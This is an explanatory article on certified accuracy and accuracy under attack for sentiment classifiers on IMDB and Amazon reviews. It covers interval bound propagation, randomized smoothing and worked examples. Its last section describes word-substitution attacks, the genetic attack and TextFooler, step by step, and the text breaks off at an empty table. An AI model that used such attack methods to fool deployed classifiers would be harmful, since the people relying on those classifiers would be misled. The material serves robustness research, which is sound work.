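# Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for sentiment classifiers on IMDB and Amazon reviews

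## What does certified accuracy measure, and how does it differ from accuracy under attack?

A sentiment classifier decides from a text whether its writer liked the thing described. Researchers often test these classifiers on customer reviews because the reviewer's rating provides the correct answer. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both measure how well a classifier withstands changes to a review's wording that preserve its meaning. Certified accuracy is the share of test reviews that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels are proven not to change under any rewording of a specified kind. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular search program has looked for a rewording that makes it answer wrongly.

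Changing one word in a review can change how a classifier labels it. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network, which processes short windows of neighbouring words, on IMDB film reviews. The network correctly classified a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered". In another review, a search program had to change 15 words before the classification flipped.

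That network is small and old by current standards, but researchers still use similar examples for large language models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives one in its introduction, a sentence about an airline whose response to delays was "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" changes the model's sentiment prediction. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and "polite" is arguably fainter praise than "thoughtful". Neither certified accuracy nor accuracy under attack establishes whether a swap preserves the meaning.

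### The two collections of reviews

The IMDB collection, published by Maas and colleagues in 2011, holds 50,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Half are for training and half for testing, and the labels are evenly split, according to *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020). Reviews can run to hundreds of words, so an attacker has many places to make a change.

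The Amazon collection is far larger, with 34,686,770 product reviews and five labels according to *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020). There is also a two-label version, whose scores are on a different scale. The tests take a lot of computation, so researchers run them only on samples. Ye and colleagues used random subsets of 1,250 IMDB and 6,500 Amazon test reviews, and Jia and colleagues used 1,000 IMDB reviews because their attack was slow on long texts.

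### Which edits count

Neither measure means anything until someone states which rewordings count. In most of the work on these two collections the rewordings are word swaps. Write a review $x$ as a sequence of words $x_1, \ldots, x_L$. Each word has a synonym set $S(x,i)$, which contains the word itself and whatever may replace it. The allowed edits of $x$ are all the texts that one can build by picking one member from each set:

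$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

$B(x)$ always includes the unedited review. If the only allowed changes to a sentence are "made" to "delivered", "best" to "better" and "films" to "movies", the sentence has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 allowed versions, including the original.

Jia and colleagues drew their synonym sets from a word-vector space, where words used in similar ways lie close together. Each word could be replaced by up to eight near neighbours, and a language model ruled out those that made the text too improbable. Jia and colleagues based the sets on the original review and kept them fixed as words were swapped. In the earlier attack they built on, by Alzantot and colleagues, each swap changed which further swaps were allowed, and the same word could change several times and drift from its meaning. A search program can work under such rules, but a proof about every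 allowed edit is much harder to state when the set keeps changing.

Ye and colleagues' synonym sets contain every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector (1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction), and the attacker may swap every word in the review at once. Both papers report certified accuracy on IMDB against synonym swaps, but they allow different swaps.

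### Four accuracies and an inequality

Each of the four measures scores a classifier $f$ as 1 or 0 on each test review $x$ with correct label $y$. The accuracy is the average score over the test set.

- Clean accuracy scores 1 if $f(x) = y$.
- Robust accuracy scores 1 if $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$.
- Accuracy under attack scores 1 if $f(A(x)) = y$, where $A(x)$ is the text in $B(x)$ that the attack returns. If the classifier is already wrong on the unedited review, the attack returns that review and the score is 0.
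- Certified accuracy scores 1 if a proof method establishes that $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$, and 0 if it does not manage to.

Robust accuracy is the quantity that people want, but a review usually has too many allowed versions to check them all. Jia and colleagues calculated that the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions under their rules, and that the largest number for any review is $10^{271}$. If each swappable word can stay as it is or take one of eight replacements, 33 such words give more than $10^{31}$ versions. A computer that classified a billion versions per second would need about 300 trillion years to check the median review.

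When a review has few possible edited versions, robust accuracy can be computed by trying them all, and the result is called exhaustive accuracy. If an attacker may change only one word of a 200-word review, and each word has eight replacements, there are 1,600 edited versions to try. With exactly two changes, there are about 1.27 million, and trying every version soon becomes impractical as more changes are allowed.

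So researchers bracket the number instead. A valid proof succeeds only where the thing it proves is true, so a review that scores 1 for certified accuracy must also score 1 for robust accuracy. And $A(x)$ is one of the texts in $B(x)$, so a classifier that is right on all of them is right on that one. Average both statements over the test set, and add that an attack can only lose reviews and never win them back:

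$$\text{certified} \le \text{robust} \le \text{under attack} \le \text{clean}$$

For this reason, Jia and colleagues report both certified accuracy, as a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack, as an upper bound. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness for image classifiers, also describe proofs and attacks as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides. The inequality holds regardless of how the proofs work or how the attack searches, as long as the proofs are valid and the attack makes only allowed changes.

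### When the inequality holds

The derivation used the same classifier, test reviews and set of allowed edits for both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Published pairs of these numbers often differ in at least one of the three.

Both numbers must describe the same model, and it is easy to break this condition without noticing. Ye and colleagues use randomized smoothing, in which an ordinary model (the base classifier) classifies many randomly altered copies of the review and the majority label becomes the prediction. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies only to it. An attack on the base classifier therefore gives no upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy.

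The test reviews also have to match, although a mismatch usually distorts the comparison only a little. The same model scores slightly differently on two random subsets of the same collection. With 1,000 reviews and a true accuracy of 80%, measured accuracy will be within about 2.5 percentage points of that 95% of the time. A gap of a point or two between a certified score on one subset and an attack score on another could be due to sampling alone.

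The attack must make only edits that the proof covers, but it need not be able to make all of them. For example, accuracy under an attack limited to five word swaps is still at or above the certified accuracy for unlimited swaps, because the proof covers every text the attack can produce. But if the attack can use a word that the proof left out, a certified review can be misclassified even though the proof is correct.

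For smoothing, "proved" means proved with high probability. Nobody can compute the exact vote over all random copies, so the method samples copies and allows for sampling error. Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies per review and accepted a 1% chance of certifying a review that does not qualify. In the worst case, that means an average of about a dozen wrong certificates among 1,250 reviews, or one percentage point. The interval method of Jia and colleagues, covered in the next section, does not have this risk because it involves no sampling.

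### Where the metric comes from

Ye and colleagues credit certified accuracy to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's work on image classifiers, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Cohen and colleagues defined certified accuracy at radius $r$ as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a label that provably stays the same under any change to the image smaller than $r$. Because they too relied on sampling, they reported an "approximate" certified accuracy, with a 0.1% chance of error per image. They found that it differed negligibly from the exact quantity at such small error rates. Their procedure abstains when the sampled votes are too close to call, and an abstention counts as a failure.

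A certificate proves that the classifier gives the same prediction for every version of a review, but that prediction may be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only the certified reviews that the classifier labels correctly. Ye and colleagues include correctness in their definition of "certified robust", so their share of certified reviews equals their certified accuracy.

The radius also has to be defined differently for text than for images. Wang and colleagues count changed words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, count insertions, deletions and substitutions together, which covers many texts that synonym swaps alone can't produce. Under either definition, certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, and a single percentage describes only one radius. Methods with the same certified accuracy can also differ greatly in how many texts their certificates cover. Huang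 and colleagues report that, at the same certified accuracy as earlier methods, their method increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

### Ten reviews

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten reviews right. When it is attacked, it still gets six right. A proof method applied to the same classifier and reviews, with the same allowed edits, certifies five.

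| Reviews | Unedited | After the attack | Proof found | Right on every allowed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | yes | yes |
| 6 | right | right | no | unknown |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong | no | no |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | no | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 50%. We know whether the classifier is robust on nine of the ten reviews. It is certified on reviews 1 to 5, and it misclassifies reviews 9 and 10 even without an attack. For reviews 7 and 8, the attack found altered texts that the classifier gets wrong, which anyone can check by running it on them. Review 6 is not certified, but the attack failed on it too, so robust accuracy is either 50% or 60%, depending on that review.

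The classifier gets review 6 right as written, one attack found no edit that makes it wrong, and one proof method failed to certify the review. These results don't settle whether the classifier is robust on this review. The attack may have missed a harmful edit, or there may be none and the proof method is too crude to establish that. Li and colleagues note that when a method cannot certify an example, either the example is not robust or the method is too loose. Cohen and colleagues note that the most one can conclude from a failed attack is that this attack found nothing.

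Suppose a stronger attack finds a harmful edit of review 6. Accuracy under attack then drops to 50%, which equals the certified accuracy, so robust accuracy is exactly 50%. If a tighter proof instead certifies review 6, certified accuracy rises to 60% and robust accuracy is exactly 60%. Only one of these can happen, and neither changes the classifier. If the stronger attack also fails, both scores stay the same. That failure may reasonably increase confidence that review 6 is robust, but it doesn't prove that no harmful edit exists.

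No attack should break reviews 1 to 5. If one does, the first things to check are whether it used an edit outside the set and whether it ran against the same model. The proof software may also be at fault. Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited rounding errors in computer arithmetic to fool some verification programs that were correct in theory.

Accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy always equals the share of reviews with the same outcome as review 6. The difference here is ten points. If it were sixty, the classifier could be very fragile or very robust, and no one could tell which from the two scores.

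### The classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that labels every text "positive" is perfectly robust, and this is trivial to prove because no edit can change its output. On the IMDB test set, where half the reviews are positive, its clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, robust accuracy and certified accuracy are all 50%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues plot this constant classifier as a reference line and call it "infinitely robust", though they concede that it is not a very meaningful baseline. (Their certificates concern an attacker who tampers with training labels, so their scores should not be compared with those for edited text, but the same argument applies.) The baseline is weak but still useful, because without it a reader may think 50% certified accuracy on IMDB is halfway to a perfect score, when a program that never reads the review also scores 50%.

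Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a score below 50% means something different for each. If accuracy under attack is below 50%, robust accuracy is too, and the model does worse than the constant classifier against these edits. If certified accuracy is below 50%, the model may still beat the constant classifier, but this has not been proved. With five labels, as in the Amazon task of Ye and colleagues, the baseline is the share of the most common label, which is 20% if the labels are equally frequent and higher if they are not.

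Real models can become more like the constant classifier. Jia and colleagues considered making the model treat a word, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on as the same word, which guarantees robustness to every swap. This would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The model would have been robust to swaps among these words because it could not tell them apart, so it also could not have used the differences between them to judge sentiment.

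This is why certified accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy. In 2020 Ye and colleagues varied how many related words their method could substitute for each word of a review before the vote. With up to 100 related words, their convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 88.09% on IMDB and a certified accuracy of 81.16%. With up to 1,000, the figures were 67.54% and 65.13%. The gap between clean and certified accuracy shrank from about seven points to under two and a half, so choosing by the gap alone would favor the far worse classifier. Even a classifier with a good certified score can have lower clean accuracy than one trained normally. The convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained for provable robustness in 2019 got 81% of unedited IMDB reviews right, against 89% for the one they trained normally.

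## How can one prove that no allowed edit changes the prediction?

Checking $10^{31}$ versions of a review one at a time is infeasible, so a proof has to cover them all at once. Two methods produce most of the certified scores on IMDB and Amazon reviews. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes upper and lower limits that hold for each number inside a neural network under any allowed word swaps, ending with limits on the network's output. Randomized smoothing predicts by majority vote over altered copies of the review and calculates a limit on how many votes an attacker could change. Both methods can fail to certify a review on which the classifier is robust, though for different reasons.

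### A box around each word

A network first turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so a synonym swap replaces one list with another. Researchers had already used IBP on image classifiers, and two papers at the same 2019 conference adapted it to text. Jia and colleagues wrote one, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues wrote the other, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

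In the version of Jia and colleagues, the proof starts by collecting the vectors of all the words in a synonym set and noting the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. If $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the vector of word $w$, the limits for position $i$ of the review are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

These limits describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains every synonym's vector. Each position in the review gets its own box, and a word without synonyms gets a box of zero width.

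The calculation then moves through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer computes weighted sums. To find the largest possible sum, take the upper limit of each input that has a positive weight and the lower limit of each input that has a negative one. For the smallest sum, do the reverse. Take a unit that computes $2a - 3b$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 1 and 2. Its largest value is $2 \cdot 1 - 3 \cdot 1 = -1$ and its smallest is $2 \cdot 0 - 3 \cdot 2 = -6$. For a weight vector $a$ and a constant $b$, the general rule gives the range $[\mu - r, \mu + r]$ with

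$$\mu = a^\top \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|^\top \frac{u - \ell}{2}.$$

The network then passes the weighted sum through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The usual activation functions never decrease as their input increases, so applying them to the two ends of the range gives the two ends of the output range. For example, ReLU turns the range from −6 to −1 into the single value 0.

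These two rules are enough for a convolutional network. To also handle attention layers and LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words), Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The multiplication rule takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the two ranges' endpoints, since the extremes are always among them.

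A two-label classifier typically computes one score and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. In its last step, IBP therefore certifies a positive review if the lower limit of the score is above zero, and a negative review if the upper limit is below zero. With more labels, the lower limit for the correct label must be above the upper limit for every other label. The certificate covers every allowed edit, because the range computed at each step contains every value that an allowed edit can produce.

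The procedure takes little computation. Huang and colleagues put it at two passes through the network, one for the upper limits and one for the lower. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in five seconds.

### A robust classifier that fails the test

Suppose a review is the single word "good", whose only synonym is "fine". Each word vector has two coordinates, with "good" at (2, 1) and "fine" at (1, 2). The classifier computes the score $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$. Both words score +0.5, so the prediction is "positive" either way and the classifier is robust on this review.

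Interval bound propagation (IBP) can't prove that the prediction stays the same in this example. Each coordinate ranges from 1 to 2, so IBP bounds the score over a square that includes the corner (1, 1), where the score is −0.5. No word has those coordinates, so no attacker can reach that corner, but it still puts the lower bound below zero and the test fails.

The square is a poor fit for two points on a diagonal. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by adding a trainable layer that moves the word vectors before the boxes are drawn. In the example, such a layer could replace the two coordinates with their sum and their difference. "Good" moves to (3, 1) and "fine" to (3, −1). The box around them now has no width in the first coordinate, the score is that coordinate minus 2.5, and its lower limit is +0.5. (The real layer also applies ReLU, which changes −1 to 0 and does no harm here.)

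Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it instead of after it, Jia and colleagues couldn't train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their IMDB development reviews, little better than the constant classifier. When they included the layer and trained the network to make the proof succeed, the boxes became narrower, relative to the spread of the vocabulary, for 78.2% of the words that have synonyms, compared with 54.5% under normal training.

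Huang and colleagues replaced the box with a simplex because they allowed only a few swaps per text, while a box also covers texts in which every word has changed at once. The simplex is the region spanned by its corners, which are the original text and every version with a single swap. To allow up to $m$ swaps, they moved each single-swap corner $m$ times as far from the original. They then passed the corners through the first layer and took the smallest and largest results. From the second layer on, they used ordinary intervals.

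With one swap allowed, the corners in the example are "good" and "fine" themselves. Both score +0.5, so the proof succeeds. But the simplex gets looser as $m$ grows. If an attacker may change every word of a 200-word review, each corner lies 200 times as far from the original as the swap that produced it. The IMDB results concern unlimited swaps in long reviews, so the box is the more sensible choice there.

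The choice of word vectors also affects how much empty space the shape contains. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary vectors with "counter-fitted" ones, which place synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. On short film-review texts, the counter-fitted vectors raised the number of examples that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%, even for normally trained networks.

### Why the ranges widen inside the network

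Even a perfect fit at the input would not make the proof exact. Suppose a number $v$ is between 0 and 1, two units both copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.1. The output is always 0.1. But IBP tracks each copy's range separately, so it allows one copy to be 0 while the other is 1, and computes an output range from −0.9 to 1.1.

Many quantities in a real network depend on the same inputs, so interval calculations can combine values that can't occur together, and this can happen again at each layer. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, gives this as the reason intervals tend to grow with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues studied only shallow networks and expected looser bounds in deeper ones.

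LSTMs repeat their calculation for every word, which makes the chain of steps long. Jia and colleagues suspected that this amplifies the looseness of the bounds, and their best LSTM did have a lower certified accuracy on IMDB than their convolutional network, at 63.0% against 74.2%. To find out whether long chains rule out certification altogether, they trained an LSTM for provable robustness on an artificial task. It had to predict whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word between them with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. This shows that certification is possible through a chain of repeated steps, but the sequences had at most ten words, and a film review can have hundreds.

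Some methods get tighter results by replacing the flat upper and lower limits with sloping ones that follow the inputs, but they require much more computation, as *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) points out. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) recommends checking networks with affine arithmetic, which keeps track of which quantities share an input. In the example with two copies, affine arithmetic returns exactly 0.1.

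Plain interval analysis can fail to prove robustness however the network's weights are chosen. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for a simple dataset of three points on a line, no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape can be what the paper calls completely provably robust with interval analysis. This worst-case result doesn't measure how much certified accuracy is lost on film reviews.

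### Training the network to suit the proof

IBP can certify almost no predictions of a normally trained network. Jia and colleagues certified only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for a convolutional network trained this way. They got the 74.2% with a network of the same design that they had trained so that IBP could certify its predictions.

Training normally lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. IBP can also compute an upper limit on that loss over all allowed edits, and because simple formulas produce this limit, training can push it down in the same way. Jia and colleagues minimized a mixture of the two:

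$$(1-\kappa)\,\text{loss on the original review} + \kappa\,\text{upper limit on the loss over all edits}.$$

For IMDB, training used a higher $\kappa$ of 0.8, which put most of the weight on the upper limit. Many settings of a network's parameters classify the training reviews about equally well, and the extra term favors those that keep the ranges narrow.

Training gives higher certified accuracy if the boxes start small. For the convolutional network, Jia and colleagues started each box as a point and grew it to full size over 40 rounds of training. Using full-sized boxes from the start cut the network's certified accuracy on development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6%. A simpler network, which averages the word vectors and ignores word order, fell from 68.8% to 46.6%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on details of training that don't affect whether the proof is valid.

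The evidence so far suggests that a tighter proof method is not better for training. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* notes that training with IBP, which gives the least accurate limits, has produced the best results in practice. The same paper finds that IBP works reasonably well on networks trained to be robust but fails on ordinary ones.

Huang and colleagues tested networks trained this way on short film-review texts with up to three typing errors, where they could still try every version. IBP certified about as many texts as the exhaustive check did, and it needed two passes per text, while the exhaustive check needed up to 1,436,026.

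Training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy. The provably robust convolutional network of Jia and colleagues classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the normally trained network got right on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggested that better optimization or tighter limits might.

A network can also score well without becoming usefully robust, by relying on words that an attacker can't change. Words outside the vocabulary used to build the synonym sets have no synonyms, so training for certified accuracy encourages a network to rely on them. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted all such words from the reviews. This removes only part of the incentive, because 24,389 of the 50,000 words they kept have no synonyms either.

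### Limits on slopes

Some recent work replaces intervals with limits on slopes. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, call IBP computationally intensive and overly conservative. They calculate a number $M_{ij}$ that the slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ never exceeds in size. If an edit changes the inputs by amounts $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most

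$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

The limit is valid, but it isn't always tighter than a box. In the "good" and "fine" example, both slopes are 1, and the swap lowers one coordinate by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the two changes cancel. The formula adds their absolute values instead, which allows the score to fall by 2, from +0.5 to −1.5. This is looser than the box's lower limit of −0.5.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second term that limits how fast the slopes change. For a fixed $M$, this can't tighten the certified robustness, because the first term is already a valid limit and the second is never negative. They say that it does give tighter certified robustness, but any benefit has to come from training, where they penalize both terms. A network with flatter, smoother outputs may well be harder to attack.

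These two papers use the word "certified" for accuracy under attack, which is not a lower bound on robust accuracy. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, which is the share of reviews that survived one search program, particle swarm optimization. Bouri and colleagues report 92.3% for a convolutional network against the same attack, but they ran it only on reviews that the network had classified correctly. The network's clean accuracy was 79.4%, so about 73% of all reviews would survive.

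### Proof by majority vote

IBP needs access to every weight in the network and a separate rule for every kind of layer. Ye and colleagues designed SAFER to certify any classifier, including BERT, a large pretrained language model much deeper than the networks certified in 2019. SAFER needs only the labels that the classifier returns.

The method uses two sets of words for each word $x$. The synonym set $S_x$ contains the replacements an attacker may use. The perturbation set $P_x$, which is usually larger, contains the replacements the method uses to make random copies of a review. To make a copy, the method replaces each word with one drawn uniformly at random from its perturbation set, which may be the original word. The base classifier's label for each copy counts as one vote. Let $g(X,c)$ be the share of votes that label $c$ would get if all possible copies of review $X$ were counted.

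Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "fine". The copies of the new review come from a different perturbation set, but if the two sets share most of their words, most copies could have come from either review. The base classifier gives such a copy the same label whichever review it came from, so only the copies that the two reviews don't share can change the vote.

For each word, Ye and colleagues compute the overlap with the worst synonym an attacker could choose:

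$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}.$$

If each set has 100 words and they share 99, the overlap is 0.99. Because the method draws the words of a copy independently, the share of copies that two reviews have in common is the product of the overlaps of the changed words. When an attacker may change every word, the largest possible share of unshared copies is

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_{x_i}.$$

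The notation is confusing because a high $q_x$ helps the proof but a high $q_X$ hurts it. If the attacker may change only $R$ words, the product includes only the $R$ smallest overlaps.

So no allowed edit can change any label's share of the vote by more than $q_X$. The argument requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of equal size, so that a shared copy is equally likely under both reviews. Ye and colleagues build the sets in a way that ensures this.

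In the worst case, the correct label $y$ loses $q_X$ and the runner-up $y_B$ gains $q_X$. The correct label is sure to stay ahead if

$$g(X,y) - g(X,y_B) - 2q_X > 0.$$

Wang and colleagues later used the same kind of argument for large language models, with copies that hide words at random.

### How many words can an attacker change?

Because Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a sample of $n$ copies, they subtract a safety margin of

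$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log|\mathcal{Y}|}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. With 5,000 copies, a 1% chance of error and two labels, the margin is about 0.046. With the five Amazon labels it is about 0.050.

Suppose 95% of the sampled copies of a review vote "positive" and 5% vote "negative", so the lead is 0.90. Every replaceable word has an overlap of 0.99. What is left of the lead then depends on how many such words the review contains:

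| Replaceable words | Product of overlaps | Votes at risk, $2q_X$ | Left after the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.191 | 0.663 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.790 | 0.064 |
| 55 | 0.575 | 0.849 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0.547 | 0.906 | −0.052 |

The method certifies the review with 50 replaceable words but not the one with 60, although the lead in the vote is 0.90 for both. Drawing more copies wouldn't help certify the second review, because its lead is below the required 0.906 even before any allowance for sampling error.

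Even with a unanimous vote, which makes the lead 1, a proof using 5,000 copies fails if the product of the overlaps is below about 0.52. This limits a review to 64 replaceable words if each has an overlap of 0.99, 12 at 0.95, and six at 0.90. A film review can easily contain more than 12 words with synonyms, so on IMDB the method needs overlaps very close to 1.

### Choosing the perturbation sets

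Overlaps are high when synonyms have nearly the same perturbation set. Ye and colleagues achieve this by following chains of synonyms. If "good" is a synonym of "fine" and "fine" is a synonym of "nice", all three belong to one group, even if "good" and "nice" aren't synonyms. A word's perturbation set is its whole group if the group has at most $K$ words. Otherwise, the set contains the $K$ members whose vectors are most similar to the word's own.

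When the whole group fits within $K$ words, all its members have the same perturbation set, so their overlap is exactly 1 and an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for another. When the group is larger, words such as "good" and "fine" each get a different list of their nearest $K$ words. Only these larger groups contribute to $q_X$.

Ye and colleagues tried five values of $K$ on IMDB in 2020, using a convolutional network as the base classifier:

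| $K$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

Certified accuracy is almost the same at $K = 20$ and $K = 1{,}000$, the two ends of the table. With $K = 20$, the smoothed classifier labels 88% of reviews correctly, but the perturbation sets of synonyms differ so much that the proof fails on about a quarter of the correctly labeled reviews. With $K = 1{,}000$, the proof succeeds on nearly every review that the classifier labels correctly, but the classifier gets a third of all reviews wrong.

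Clean accuracy falls because of the random copies. A larger perturbation set includes words further along the chain, which can mean something quite different from the original word. Jia and colleagues found one class of 19,122 linked words that contains both "good" and "bad". Another 24,389 words have no neighbours, which leaves only about 6,500 of the 50,000 words for groups of moderate size.

Ye and colleagues defined synonyms by a different rule, so their groups won't have the same sizes. If the sizes are similarly uneven, then at a moderate $K$ the words in the small groups cause no loss, and the words in the giant group cause most of it. A $K$ large enough to cover the giant group would be unreasonable, because the random copies would swap "good" and "bad" freely. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their way of building the sets is a heuristic and may not be the best.

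The base classifier also has to classify these odd copies well, so Ye and colleagues trained it on reviews they had randomly reworded in the same way. For BERT, they adjusted only the top layer.

### How tight is the vote bound?

Ye and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible given only the perturbation sets and the vote shares of the correct label and the runner-up on the original review. For any such shares, some base classifier produces exactly those shares and has an allowed edit that lowers the correct label's share by $q_X$ and raises the runner-up's by $q_X$ (or as far as 0 and 1 permit). This information isn't enough to rule that classifier out, so no stronger guarantee can be proved from it.

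The actual classifier may be much more robust than the bound suggests. In the earlier example of a review with 50 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99, about 39.5% of the review's copies are unshared, meaning that the attacked review could not have produced them. Each word has only a 1% chance of marking a copy as unshared, so an unshared copy contains just 1.3 such words on average. The bound nevertheless allows for a classifier that answers "positive" on as many of the original review's unshared copies as the vote permits and "negative" on all of the attacked review's. One unusual word in 50 is very unlikely to determine a sentiment classifier's answer every time and always in the attacker's favor.

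The smoothing bound is loose because the method doesn't use the model's weights, so it has to assume the worst case for every unshared copy. IBP does use the weights, so its bounds can reflect what the network computes, but it doesn't track how the intermediate values depend on each other. Smoothing avoids that problem because it runs the base classifier on real texts instead of passing ranges through its layers.

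Smoothing also works for models that word-by-word boxes don't fit. Huang and colleagues used IBP to certify character-level networks against typing errors that replace one character with another in the same place, so Ye and colleagues' claim that IBP can't be applied to networks that read characters or parts of words is too broad. Synonym swaps are harder to certify for such networks because synonyms can differ in length, as "fine" and "excellent" do, and this shifts everything after the swapped word.

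### What a smoothing certificate promises

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over 5,000 classifications per review, or 6.25 million for a test sample of 1,250 reviews. Anyone who certifies a smoothed BERT but deploys ordinary BERT to avoid this computation has no guarantee.

The smoothed classifier is an idealization because its answer depends on the exact vote shares. A deployed system has to estimate those shares from a fresh sample of copies of each review. If an attacker has brought the true vote close to a tie, the certificate still guarantees that the correct label has the larger share, but a sample may favor the other label by chance.

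## How is accuracy under attack measured, and how far can it overstate robustness?

An attack is a program that looks for one allowed edit that changes how a classifier labels a review. It alters the review slightly, submits it to the classifier, and uses the answer to choose the next change. Each text it submits is a query. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three parts of an attack: the set of texts it may produce, the algorithm that searches them, and the number of queries allowed. Changing any of these can change the accuracy under attack, even if the classifier stays the same.

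The next two attacks need only the classifier's label and its confidence in that label, not the network's weights.

### The genetic attack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that alters reviews using a genetic algorithm. Its basic step replaces one word. The program picks a word at random, favoring words with many near neighbors in a word-vector space, and collects up to eight of those neighbors. It keeps the four that fit the surrounding words best, as ranked by a language model. It then tries each of the four in the review and chooses the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

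The attack starts by applying this move to 60 copies of the review. If the classifier mislabels the most promising copy, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise that copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and the program fills the other 59 places with "children". Each child has two parents from the current generation, and copies that come closer to fooling the classifier are more likely to be parents. The child takes each word from one of its parents at random, and then the program applies the move to it. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", their child may have both changes.

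These two swaps come from a real example. The classifier was 78% confident that a review complaining of "terrible acting, terrible plot" was negative. The attack changed every "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier then labeled the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

Alzantot and colleagues allowed 20 generations, let the attack change at most 20% of the words, and cut the reviews to 100 words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews they tried. When they repeated the basic move on a single copy, without breeding, it succeeded on 52%. Jia and colleagues kept the population of 60 but allowed 40 generations and confined the attack to their fixed synonym sets. Attacking their provably robust convolutional network on 1,000 reviews took over three hours.

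### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, saves queries by first working out which words matter most. It proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall, and leave out common words such as "the".
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 neighbors whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. Keep those with the same part of speech.
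3. Try each neighbor in the review. A sentence encoder, which turns a whole text into one vector, measures how similar the new text is to the old one. Discard the neighbor if the similarity is too low.
4. If any remaining neighbor flips the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop.
5. If none does, keep the neighbor that most lowers the confidence in the correct label, provided that one of them lowers it, and go on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

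Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB test reviews in 2019, against three normally trained classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
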